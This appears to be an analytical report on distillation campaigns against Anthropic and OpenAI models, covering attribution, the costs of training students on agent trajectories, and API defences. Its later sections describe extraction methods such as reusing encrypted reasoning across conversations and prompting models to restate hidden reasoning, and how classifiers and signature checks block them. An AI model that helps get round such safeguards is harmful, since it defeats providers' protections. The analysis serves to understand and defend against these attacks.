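| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |
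| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and Anthropic says the campaign targeted software engineering and other long agentic tasks. The counts for Moonshot and Xiaomi overlap with the customer cases above, so the table doesn't isolate queries the companies wrote themselves.

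An exchange is also much smaller than a trajectory, because an agent normally uses one exchange for each tool call. If MiniMax's runs were as long as the average session in SWE-chat, with one tool call per exchange, its 13 million exchanges would make about 120,000 trajectories, not many more than Raoof and colleagues used. By the same rough conversion, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would make about 1.4 million trajectories. Shorter tasks would raise both estimates, and failed or repeated runs would lower the number worth training on.

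Distillation may not require this many exchanges. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can significantly improve coding, agentic work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Results from small terminal-agent datasets also suggest that less data can be enough.

A campaign against OpenAI, much smaller than those Anthropic has reported, sought the models' protected reasoning, which ordinary records of trajectories lack. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes how the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden text without breaking its encryption or getting into the company's databases. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI first saw this activity on 1 July and observed 16,000 matching prompts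 from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation.

Four prompts per user is unremarkable traffic, so the pattern is visible only across many accounts. Since then OpenAI has fixed the flaw and closed whole networks of accounts. It sometimes bans tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's November statement.

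### Who was behind the accounts

Proxies hide their customers, so a provider has to work out who sent the queries. In February Anthropic said it had high confidence in each attribution and described its evidence in general terms. It used IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Moonshot's request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

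These are sensible clues, and it would be hard to explain all of them by chance. But Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, a day after the disclosure, that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits. A trial would have let the accused companies challenge the evidence.

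The total for each company is less certain than the company's identity. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic has had to divide traffic from shared networks between customers. If it assigned some requests to the wrong company, or mistook ordinary use for distillation, its total for a campaign could be wrong even if the campaign was real.

OpenAI disclosed less. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI's report cites no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI said it was withholding further details for security reasons.

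In the joint advisory, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. This may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with the authorities and other laboratories, and the agencies may be relying partly on the same evidence. The entries on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax list the teacher models and the skills taken but don't explain how the agencies know.

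Those lists can at least be compared with the calendar, and the one for DeepSeek has a problem. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled twelve US models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025. Several of the supposed teachers came out later:

| Model on the advisory's list for DeepSeek | Public release | Available before the original R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
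|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The Frontier Model Forum describes GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the leading models of late spring 2025, which fits these dates. The most charitable explanation is that the agencies meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating during 2025, and gave an end date that was too early. Even so, none of the Claude models on the list could have helped train the R1 that made DeepSeek famous.

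Other entries look careless. The list includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't exactly match any OpenAI release name. Moonshot's campaign supposedly began by mid-2025, yet its teachers include GPT-3, a model from 2020. Names and dates are among the few details in the advisory that an outsider can check, so these errors are a reason for caution about its broader claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work. The errors don't show that the campaigns never happened.

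The charge about Kimi K3 is harder to settle. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. The advisory repeats the accusation and says the data was used to train K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late for that, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 24 June that Anthropic had shut off access to the model about two weeks earlier, after the US government placed export controls on it. Someone could have collected its outputs at least five weeks before K3's release. That might be enough time for a late round of fine-tuning, but hardly enough to build a model around those outputs.

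Anthropic's September report doesn't support the charge. It describes Moonshot's use of Claude at length and says the vast majority of customer requests in the ten-day sample went to Opus models. The only distillation case it mentions involving Fable appears to be Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's cyber skills. Anthropic presents these as selected cases, so it may know of others. Still, it is strange that Anthropic left out the most prominent accusation, since Moonshot supposedly copied its model.

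*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers had already objected in July that the government offered no evidence, and that some of them pointed to K3's technical innovations. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation. After the advisory appeared, a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called it a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The article also notes that the advisory says only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, not that it directed them.

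Several Chinese laboratories probably collected Claude's outputs on a large scale. Anthropic has several kinds of evidence, and the denials don't offer another explanation for the accounts. The totals for each company are less certain, and the advisory's model-by-model lists are even less certain.

### Logs taken from users' machines

None of the cases above shows a model trained on session logs taken from users' machines. MiniMax's use of Claude Code would have produced such logs, but the advisory doesn't say that MiniMax trained on them. SenseTime bought records of ordinary work, but the intermediaries had captured them in transit. SWE-chat contains sessions that programmers made public, and its published findings are about the programmers.

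The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no company trains a student on session logs it already has. Anthropic and OpenAI found the campaigns by monitoring requests to their own servers. Training on existing logs requires no new requests, so the provider would see nothing unusual.

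## What recorded trajectories cost and what they save

Logs of finished work cost nothing to generate, but a firm that orders new trajectories has to pay the teacher's provider for them. At current prices, those tokens cost less than staff time, so using existing logs saves less than it might seem to. A firm has to run tens of thousands of tasks on its student model before it recovers what it spent.

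### The price of 10,000 usable trajectories

Suppose someone wants $N$ usable trajectories, and a share $q$ of the teacher's runs passes the filter. The teacher then has to make $N/q$ runs, and the student costs

$$C = \frac{N}{q}\,\big(p_F F + p_K K + p_O O + e\big) + B + T .$$

Here $F$, $K$ and $O$ are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens in an average run, and each $p$ is the price of one token of the corresponding type. Machine time costs $e$ per run, staff time for preparing tasks and tests costs $B$, and training costs $T$.

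Most of an agent's input is cached, because the harness resends the whole conversation with each request. Providers store text they have already processed and charge much less to read it again.

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a public set of coding trajectories, includes the token counts needed to estimate what such trajectories cost to produce. The company had an open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempt 51,201 tasks about five times each, and 155,144 of the 258,134 runs (60%) passed the tests. An average run made 61 requests and reached about 41,000 tokens. Because each request resent the earlier text, the model read 1.75 million tokens per run, about 1.58 million of them from the cache and 167,000 fresh, and wrote 11,300.

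At that pass rate, 10,000 usable trajectories require 16,638 runs. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, $5 per million input tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 9 November 2026) lists Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most expensive general model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) gives that model's price for cached reads as $0.20 per million tokens. The open models' prices come from *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (Solvimon, 25 November 2026), a comparison by a billing-software vendor.

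| Teacher | Fresh input (dollars) | Cached input (dollars) | Output (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27,700 | 5,300 | 7,500 | 40,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13,900 | 5,300 | 3,800 | 22,900 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5,500 | 5,300 | 1,900 | 12,700 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | 1,800 | 600 | 400 | 2,800 |

These totals assume that every teacher has the same token use, pass rate and cache miss rate as Together AI's. They also assume that all fresh input to the Claude models is written to the cache, which costs 25% more than normal input.

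These figures are rough estimates. Solvimon notes that recent Claude models use about 30% more tokens for the same text, which would raise the Opus bill to $29,800. Claude also writes long reasoning traces, which the customer pays for and Together AI's teacher did not produce. If they tripled the output, they would add $7,500. With better caching, a run that sent each token uncached only once would bring the Opus total down to about $12,900.

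The pass rate matters as much. If Opus passed 80% of the time, the bill would fall to $17,200. *OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder set in nine programming languages, with 207,489 trajectories, of which 65,244 solved the task. The paper gives the pass rate as about 40.6%, but 65,244 out of 207,489 is about 31%. At 31%, the Opus bill would be nearly $44,000.

Machine time is cheap by comparison. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for a container, an isolated environment where an agent can run code. If each run takes an hour, containers for the whole set cost about $800.

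Getting tasks with working tests is harder. At Together AI's rate of about three usable runs per task, 10,000 trajectories require about 3,300 tasks. The company took its tasks from existing public collections. Building new ones means discarding most candidates. *SWE-Next* (2026) executed 102,582 candidates and kept 2,308, about one in 44. The example assumes public tasks and 300 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, or $30,000.

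Training costs less than the staff time. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on three passes through 10,000 trajectories of 41,400 tokens each would therefore take about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations. An H100 graphics processor running at 40% of its peak would need about 166 hours, and the example doubles that to allow for long inputs.

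*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $2,000 for 40 days of processor time, or about $2.08 an hour. At that rate, one training run costs about $700. Few teams succeed on their first run, so the example budgets $6,900 for ten runs.

The total for an Opus-trained student is then about $60,600. Staff time makes up half of it, the teacher's tokens 38% and training 11%. The staff hours are a guess, but they would have to be about a quarter lower for the tokens to become the largest item.

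Shen and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, found a way to avoid most of the work on tests. Their teacher first changes some code, starting from a randomly chosen function, and writes a description of the change. It then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the sets of changed lines in the first and second attempts, the score is

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}.$$

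If the first attempt changed ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, $r$ is 0.6. At the scales tested, students trained on trajectories chosen this way did as well as students trained on test-verified ones. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified and cost $2,000 to train, including data generation. The $2,000 covers computing but not the salaries of one researcher and two engineers.

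### When the logs already exist

A firm that trains on logs of work it has already paid for avoids the teacher's $22,900 fee but takes on other work.

The firm first needs enough logs. Ordinary sessions are messier than chosen tasks, and the users in *SWE-chat* objected to nearly half of the agent's turns. If a third of sessions are usable, the firm needs 30,000 to get 10,000 usable ones. Product Compass' *Claude Code Pricing* reports 440 Claude Code sessions by one user in a month, and at that rate one heavy user would take 68 months to produce 30,000. Claude Code deletes logs after 30 days by default, so a firm that hadn't planned ahead would need roughly 68 such users to collect enough within a month.

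The logs also contain other people's words and code. Employees may have to agree to the new use, as may customers whose files the agent opened. The example includes 100 hours for this.

Converting the files takes less effort than it used to, because firms now sell conversion as a service. dltHub standardises the agent traces a company already collects, and its partner distil labs trains a cheaper replacement model on them. The example includes 150 hours for conversion and cleaning.

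Removing passwords and private data from the logs is the expensive part. A student trained on the logs may repeat whatever is left in them to someone else. A scanner catches passwords in standard formats but may miss a customer's name in a test file. If a person spends three minutes checking each of the 10,000 usable sessions, the review takes 500 hours and costs $50,000 at $100 an hour.

In *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, the research firm SemiAnalysis took the safest approach to publishing Claude Code sessions that users had volunteered. It removed all prompts, code, tool arguments and tool results. The remaining lengths and timings are useful for testing servers, but nobody could train an agent on them.

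Most old logs have no test environment, but a model can judge whether a session succeeded. Reading 30,000 sessions of 41,400 tokens each would cost about $2,500 at the input price of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains models specifically to judge coding trajectories, using both successful and failed runs from Together AI's set. Failed runs, which cost as much as successful ones, therefore have some value too.

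| Cost | Opus 5.5 makes the trajectories (dollars) | The firm already has logs (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's tokens | 22,900 | 0 |
| Machine time for the runs | 800 | 0 |
| Preparing tasks, or converting logs | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Consent and legal work | 0 | 10,000 |
| Removing secrets | 0 | 50,000 |
| Judging success | Covered by the tests | 2,500 |
| Training, ten runs | 6,900 | 6,900 |
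| Total | 60,600 | 84,400 |

On these assumptions, using the logs costs more than buying trajectories, even though the logs themselves are free. If people check only one session in ten for secrets, the total for the logs drops to $39,400, which makes them the cheaper option. A firm that skips consent and checking would pay about $24,000, which may be why careless copiers have a cost advantage over careful ones.

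Real sessions can also be much longer than the example assumes. The median request in SemiAnalysis's set had 142,000 input tokens, compared with an average of 29,000 in Together AI's. SemiAnalysis's set excludes sessions with fewer than 20 requests, but the longer requests would still raise the cost of judging and training several times over.

A firm without test environments may not need to build one for every session. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* trained a student model first on a very large set of trajectories generated without running any code, then on a small set generated with working tests. Ahmad and colleagues report that the student scored 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified. A firm could try the same approach with a large collection of logs and a few projects rebuilt with working tests.

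Coverage is uneven in both kinds of data. Together AI warns that its tasks are mostly bug fixes and that no user interrupts or redirects the agent. A firm's own logs contain many such interruptions, but they cover only what its staff asked for. This is a serious limitation for a company selling a general model, but such coverage is close to what a firm needs if it wants its student model to do the same work as before.

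### When the student pays for itself

Let $f$ be the price of a task on the frontier agent and $s$ its price on the student. Suppose the firm tries the student first and sends its failures to the frontier agent. If the student completes a share $a$ of the tasks, and noticing a failure costs $d$, the firm recovers its costs after

$$n^{*} = \frac{C}{f - s - (1-a)(f+d)}$$

tasks. The top of the fraction is the cost of making the student, and the bottom is the average saving per task.

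With the token counts above, a run on Opus 5.5 costs $1.38. The same run on DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose price stands in for the student's, costs about $0.17, or one-eighth as much. The research firm Artificial Analysis measures costs on actual benchmark tasks, where models differ in how many tokens they use. Its benchmark cost $8,708 to run with Opus 5.5 and $1,336 with the open Qwen3.8 27B, which is about the student's size (figures reproduced in Willison, 2026). Opus 5.5 cost 6.5 times as much on that benchmark, so the eightfold estimate is slightly high.

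If the student succeeds on 61.7% of tasks, as Ahmad and colleagues' best student did on SWE-bench Verified, and tests reveal every failure at no cost, the firm saves $0.68 per task. It recovers the $60,600 after about 89,000 tasks, or about 50,000 if the student never fails.

A hundred people working at the Product Compass author's pace would get through 89,000 tasks in two months, while five people would need more than three years.

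The saving depends heavily on how much human time the failures take. If someone paid $100 an hour has to notice them, the saving disappears once each failure takes a little over a minute. The comparison is different if people finish the tasks the model cannot. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, scored 80.9% in Ahmad and colleagues' comparison, 19 points above the student. The student then costs more overall than Opus if each of its extra failures costs more than about $6.30, which buys less than four minutes of someone's time at the same rate.

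The student model makes sense for large volumes of similar tasks that a program can check, such as migrating thousands of files to a new library. It is probably not worth using for work in which a programmer reads every result, even if the student is nearly as good as the stronger agent.

The firm could also take the simpler route of using an existing cheap model. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest current models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of normal length. The same run would cost about $0.04 on Luna. A student built to save money is worth training only if it outperforms these models on the firm's own tasks.

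### Subscriptions as a subsidy

Many programmers pay a flat monthly fee instead of a price per token. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran long coding tasks on flat-fee plans until it reached their weekly limits. According to TechSpot, the firm found that a $200 Claude plan allowed about $8,000 worth of use at list prices, and a $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000.

At that rate, three months of one Claude plan, or $600, would cover the $22,900 of Opus tokens in the example. The total cost of the student would fall only from $60,600 to $38,300, because the staff and training costs remain. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of saving money this way, by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

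The figures are maximums, and list prices overstate the provider's costs. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that Anthropic breaks even on its two lower plans, so the subsidy seems to be concentrated in the most expensive one. An ordinary customer gets less than the maximum. The Product Compass author's month of sessions would have cost $1,588 at list prices, which is eight times the fee rather than forty.

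The subscription discount can also shrink without any change in the fee. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it cut the price of cached reads from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) analysed ten days of one user's Claude Code transcripts and found that cached reads had made up 67% of the cost on the previous version. Customers who paid by the token therefore saved a lot, but subscribers didn't, and within two days some reported using up a five-hour limit in 15 to 20 minutes.

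Cheap subscriptions also weaken the reason for training a student. The Product Compass author paid $200 for 440 sessions, or about $0.45 each. A student at an eighth of the list price would cost about the same. A firm whose staff stay within their plans' limits would save almost nothing by replacing the agent with a student, even one that performed equally well.

### Copying at a fraction of the cost

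Anthropic's claim that distillation copies capabilities at a fraction of the cost is easy to believe if only the data is counted. The Opus bill in the example is 2.3 cents per exchange, so even Alibaba's 151 million reported exchanges would cost about $3.4 million at today's list prices. Longer exchanges would cost more, perhaps twice as much, but a company of Alibaba's size could still afford them.

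Shen and colleagues estimate that their method matches the performance of SkyRL, an earlier agent trained with reinforcement learning, at one twenty-sixth of the cost. But SkyRL was far from the frontier, and they say that a student's performance is largely bounded by its teacher's. Where no stronger teacher exists, they expect reinforcement learning to be the only way to make further progress.

For a whole model, the saving looks smaller. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a laboratory match broad capabilities with several times less computing, but doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed similar ones on a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one of the reasons, so sixfold is an upper limit on what it saved. Savings on one narrow skill can be much larger. Epoch AI also finds that MiniMax and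 Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, and distillation doesn't remove that expense.

The saving also depends on what it is compared with. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, by a Zyphra developer, points out that American laboratories pay billions of dollars to companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, whose experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. A few cents per exchange is extremely cheap by comparison. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, compares the saving with the cost of chips instead. He describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing, because a laboratory can pay for another company's model as it uses it, without committing to a large cluster of its own.

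Recorded trajectories don't remove the cost of reinforcement learning, because the student has to generate its own attempts. If the student in the example tries each of the 3,300 tasks eight times in each of ten rounds, it makes 264,000 runs. At $0.17 each, these cost about $45,000 before any training, nearly twice the Opus bill. Every task also needs a working environment, so a firm that saved money by using logs without environments would then have to build them.

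The dispute over DeepSeek's costs also concerns the difference between one expense and the total. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gave a training cost of about $5.6 million, which news reports often repeated as the price of matching American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

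The figure covers only the cost of renting chips for the model's final training. DeepSeek states in its report that this excludes earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI thinks many claims overstate how cheap DeepSeek's R1 is.

But the agencies don't estimate how much the $5.6 million leaves out, and DeepSeek probably paid little for distilled data. At 2.3 cents per exchange, doubling the $5.6 million would have taken almost 250 million exchanges, and at five times that price, about 50 million. The large omissions are much more likely to be salaries, failed experiments and the chips themselves.

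The agencies have a better argument if "true cost" means what the American companies spent developing the skills. DeepSeek didn't pay that, so it doesn't belong in DeepSeek's accounts. But $5.6 million would understate the cost of building such a model from nothing if the model depended on a teacher model that cost far more.

### How quickly a copy goes out of date

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two months after Fable 5.1 and priced it 20% lower. Solvimon counts 14 price changes at Anthropic and 20 at OpenAI in twelve months. If the price of Opus fell by 20% just after the firm trained its student, the break-even point would rise from 89,000 tasks to about 118,000.

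A better open model can make training a student unnecessary. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, seven weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, at a fifth of Fable's price. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index and Fable 5.1 53. A firm that had spent those weeks training a student to copy Fable could have rented a model with a higher score instead. Moonshot also promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November. One index is weak evidence of how a model will perform on a particular firm's tasks, but a student that needs three years to pay for itself is a poor investment in this market.

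The student doesn't get worse when a new model appears, and a firm can use its cleaned trajectories to train a newer base model for about another $700 per run. Reusing the trajectories helps only while the old teacher is still better than the new student at the task. *Tmax* showed that data that improves one generation of models can make the next one worse.

### Using an open teacher instead

Generating the 10,000 trajectories with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $2,800 instead of $22,900. The firm could read the model's reasoning and would need no permission beyond the model's licence.

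On standard coding tasks, the difference between a weaker teacher and a stronger one is small. MiniMax-M2.5, an open model and one of Ahmad and colleagues' two teachers, scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Their student scored 61.7%, so far below both that a slightly better teacher would probably not have helped much.

The licences for both the model and the code in the trajectories still need checking. Willison (2026) reported in July that a business offering Kimi K3 as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Together AI checked each repository's licence at the exact version its tasks used and kept only repositories with permissive licences.

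A firm may not have to generate its own trajectories. Together AI, Ahmad and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues have published a total of more than 600,000 coding trajectories that anyone can download. For general coding skill, these are a cheaper starting point than the firm's own logs, because the firm doesn't have to ask employees for consent or search the data for customers' passwords.

The logs' main advantage should be knowledge of the firm's own code, but a firm can also get that from an open teacher. Shen and colleagues used an open teacher to generate about 8,000 trajectories in a single codebase, for $1,300 including training. The student trained on them matched its teacher on Django, a large Python project, while a student trained on twice as many general trajectories did not. Django is public, so the student may have learned it well before this training, and a private codebase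 could be harder to learn.

Recorded trajectories from a frontier agent are still worth paying for on tasks that open teacher models fail, such as very long or unusual ones. Those are also the tasks where student models have learned the least from imitation.

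## What a provider can limit through its API

Anyone who buys new trajectories from a closed model has to send every request through the provider's API, the interface that connects customers' programs to the model. The provider can therefore withhold part of a response, refuse a request or close an account. Anthropic and OpenAI do all three. In October and November 2026, both reported that outsiders could extract far less of their models' hidden reasoning than before. Tool calls are harder to protect because the customer's harness needs them in readable form to run them.

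### Tying reasoning to its conversation

Google once showed customers the reasoning of its Gemini models but soon hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Hiding the reasoning is fairly simple if a model answers one question and stops. But an agent needs its earlier reasoning before each new step, so the harness sends back an encrypted copy of that reasoning and the server decrypts it.

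At that point the model has the readable reasoning in its context, and the customer controls most of the other text there. The campaign that OpenAI stopped in July exploited this through a bug that let its operators use reasoning from one conversation in another. The bug has since been fixed. Johnson notes that outside researchers reported a similar bug to OpenAI in August, and OpenAI says other companies' models have the same weakness.

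Anthropic addresses this with a feature called preserved thinking, introduced with Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that the API runs two checks on the signature of each reasoning block a customer sends back.

One check is whether the model receiving a reasoning block can read it. Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from earlier Claude models, but no earlier model can read reasoning from Fable 5.1. If a conversation moves to a model that can't read a block, the API removes the block from that request and doesn't charge for it. This presumably stops people from passing the newest model's reasoning to an older model with weaker protections.

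The other check concerns everything that came before the block: the standing instructions known as the system prompt, the list of tools, and all earlier messages. Call this text $P_j$ for block $j$, and call the corresponding text in the new request $P'_j$. The block is valid only if

$$P'_j = P_j .$$

Changing the text before one block also invalidates every later block, because that text comes before them too. Suppose that in the leap-year run, the harness shortens the failure report from step 1 after the agent has finished step 3. This invalidates the reasoning from steps 2 and 3, but the reasoning from step 1 stays valid because the model wrote it before the report arrived. Depending on the developer's settings, the API either rejects the request with an error or drops the invalid blocks, and the model continues without them.

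OpenAI has a similar rule. According to O'Shei, if a user or an agent edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning that came after it. Both rules stop a customer from keeping a piece of reasoning while changing the conversation around it.

Anthropic applies the model check to every account. It enforces the check on earlier text by default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026, and that check doesn't run on some models, including Mythos 5.1. The check on earlier text should cover more proxy accounts over time, because networks that lose accounts to bans have to open new ones. 许 also reports that with Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning. A proxy network's customer therefore can't use blocks that another organisation's account produced.

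None of these measures affects the commands, file contents or test results in a trajectory, or any reasoning that the model repeats in its visible answer.

### Checking requests and outputs

Providers use classifiers to flag attempts to extract reasoning. In February, Anthropic described how DeepSeek had Claude write out the thinking behind answers that were already finished. Encrypting the model's original reasoning doesn't prevent this, because Claude writes the explanation as new text in an ordinary reply. Anthropic said at the time that it had built classifiers to detect such requests.

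By October, Anthropic was running a two-stage classifier on most of its main commercial models. 许 reports that the classifier has stopped several new kinds of attempts, including requests for Claude to restate its earlier reasoning in another form. DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI combines input and output classifiers with adversarial training, in which the model practises resisting attacks.

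OpenAI's output classifiers also read the arguments of tool calls before the customer receives them. An argument is the text that tells a tool what to do, such as `pytest` in the first step of the leap-year run. Arguments can be long, since a command may contain comments and an edit may contain whole paragraphs. Without this check, hidden reasoning could reach the customer inside a tool call even if the final answer contained none.

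Copied reasoning is hard to filter from a coding agent's output because good programmers explain their code. A comment saying that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400 may closely resemble a sentence in the model's reasoning. The classifier has to allow that comment while still catching a copied reasoning trace.

Anthropic says its classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate traffic. How many of the blocked requests are real attacks also depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of requests are extraction attempts, the classifier catches a share $t$ of them, and it wrongly blocks a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of blocked requests that are real attempts is

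$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose the provider blocks 99% of attempts ($t$) and 0.1% of other requests ($f$). If one request in a hundred is an attempt, about 91% of blocked requests are real attempts. If one in ten thousand is, only about 9% of blocked requests are real attempts. When attempts are rare, a single blocked request is therefore weak evidence against a customer, so it makes sense that Anthropic reserves its stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying.

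A low error rate is also less comfortable for agents than for chat. If a session takes 110 requests, one for each tool call in an average SWE-chat session, and the classifier wrongly blocks one request in a thousand at random, the chance of at least one wrong block is

$$1 - 0.999^{110} \approx 10\% .$$

The real figure may be much lower, since 0.1% is Anthropic's upper limit. But the errors are probably spread unevenly across customers. A customer who asks an agent to explain a strange decision is requesting something close to what a distiller wants, so people trying to audit an agent may be wrongly blocked more often than others.

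When a classifier flagged a request as suspected distillation, Anthropic at first silently weakened Fable 5's response. Researchers and competitors objected that this could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work. According to AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026), Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly send such requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

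These classifiers have little to detect when a customer wants only the agent's actions, because a request to fix a failing test is the same whether the customer plans to ship the code or train a student model on the trajectory.

### Finding accounts that work together

A provider has to compare accounts to catch people who collect ordinary-looking trajectories in bulk. In February Anthropic published an example prompt similar to ones it had seen in distillation campaigns. The prompt is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support findings with complete reasoning. One such request is not suspicious, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

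Other clues come from how the accounts behave. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had identical traffic patterns with coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading one large job across them.

Counting requests per account isn't enough. Moonshot relayed an average of fewer than six customer requests per account per day to Claude, and a programmer can easily make more than that in one coding session. A limit strict enough to stop those accounts individually would make Claude Code useless.

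Once a provider has linked the accounts, it can close them together. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. The number of bans measures effort more than success, since the operators replace banned accounts with new ones. Quick bans still help because each account collects less data before the provider closes it.

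Providers have also made new accounts harder to get. Anthropic tightened its verification of educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Johnson reports that OpenAI strengthened its sign-up checks and expanded its network monitoring after the July campaign. Proxy networks spread their traffic across third-party cloud platforms as well, so one company may see only part of a campaign. For this reason, Anthropic also shares its technical indicators with cloud providers.

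Anthropic now makes failed attempts cost money too. Since 24 September it has charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of one success is

$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

The earlier estimate for one exchange with Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 cents. If 54% of attempts succeed, each success costs about 4 cents. If only 0.2% succeed, each success takes 500 attempts on average and costs $11.50. This is only an illustration, because the two success rates come from OpenAI's tests, but it shows why charging and blocking work better together. If blocked requests were free, a distiller could fail hundreds of times and pay only for the successes.

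A company that uses one properly registered account for its own programming would trigger few of these alarms. Its staff share a payment method, as they do at every other business customer, and they work on varied tasks at normal hours. If the company later decides to train a student model on the logs, the provider would find no earlier pattern of misuse.

### What the reported results measure

OpenAI tested its defences by attacking its own models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that the average success rate of attempts to extract the model's reasoning from earlier requests fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews also gives a figure for reasoning that the model produces during the current request, and says the tests used six attack models.

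| What the attacker tried to extract | Success rate before | Success rate after | Size of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% | 270-fold |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | About 25-fold |

The difference between the rows makes sense because tying reasoning to its original conversation protects only encrypted blocks that someone tries to reuse later. OpenAI has to rely on training and classifiers to protect reasoning while the model is writing it.

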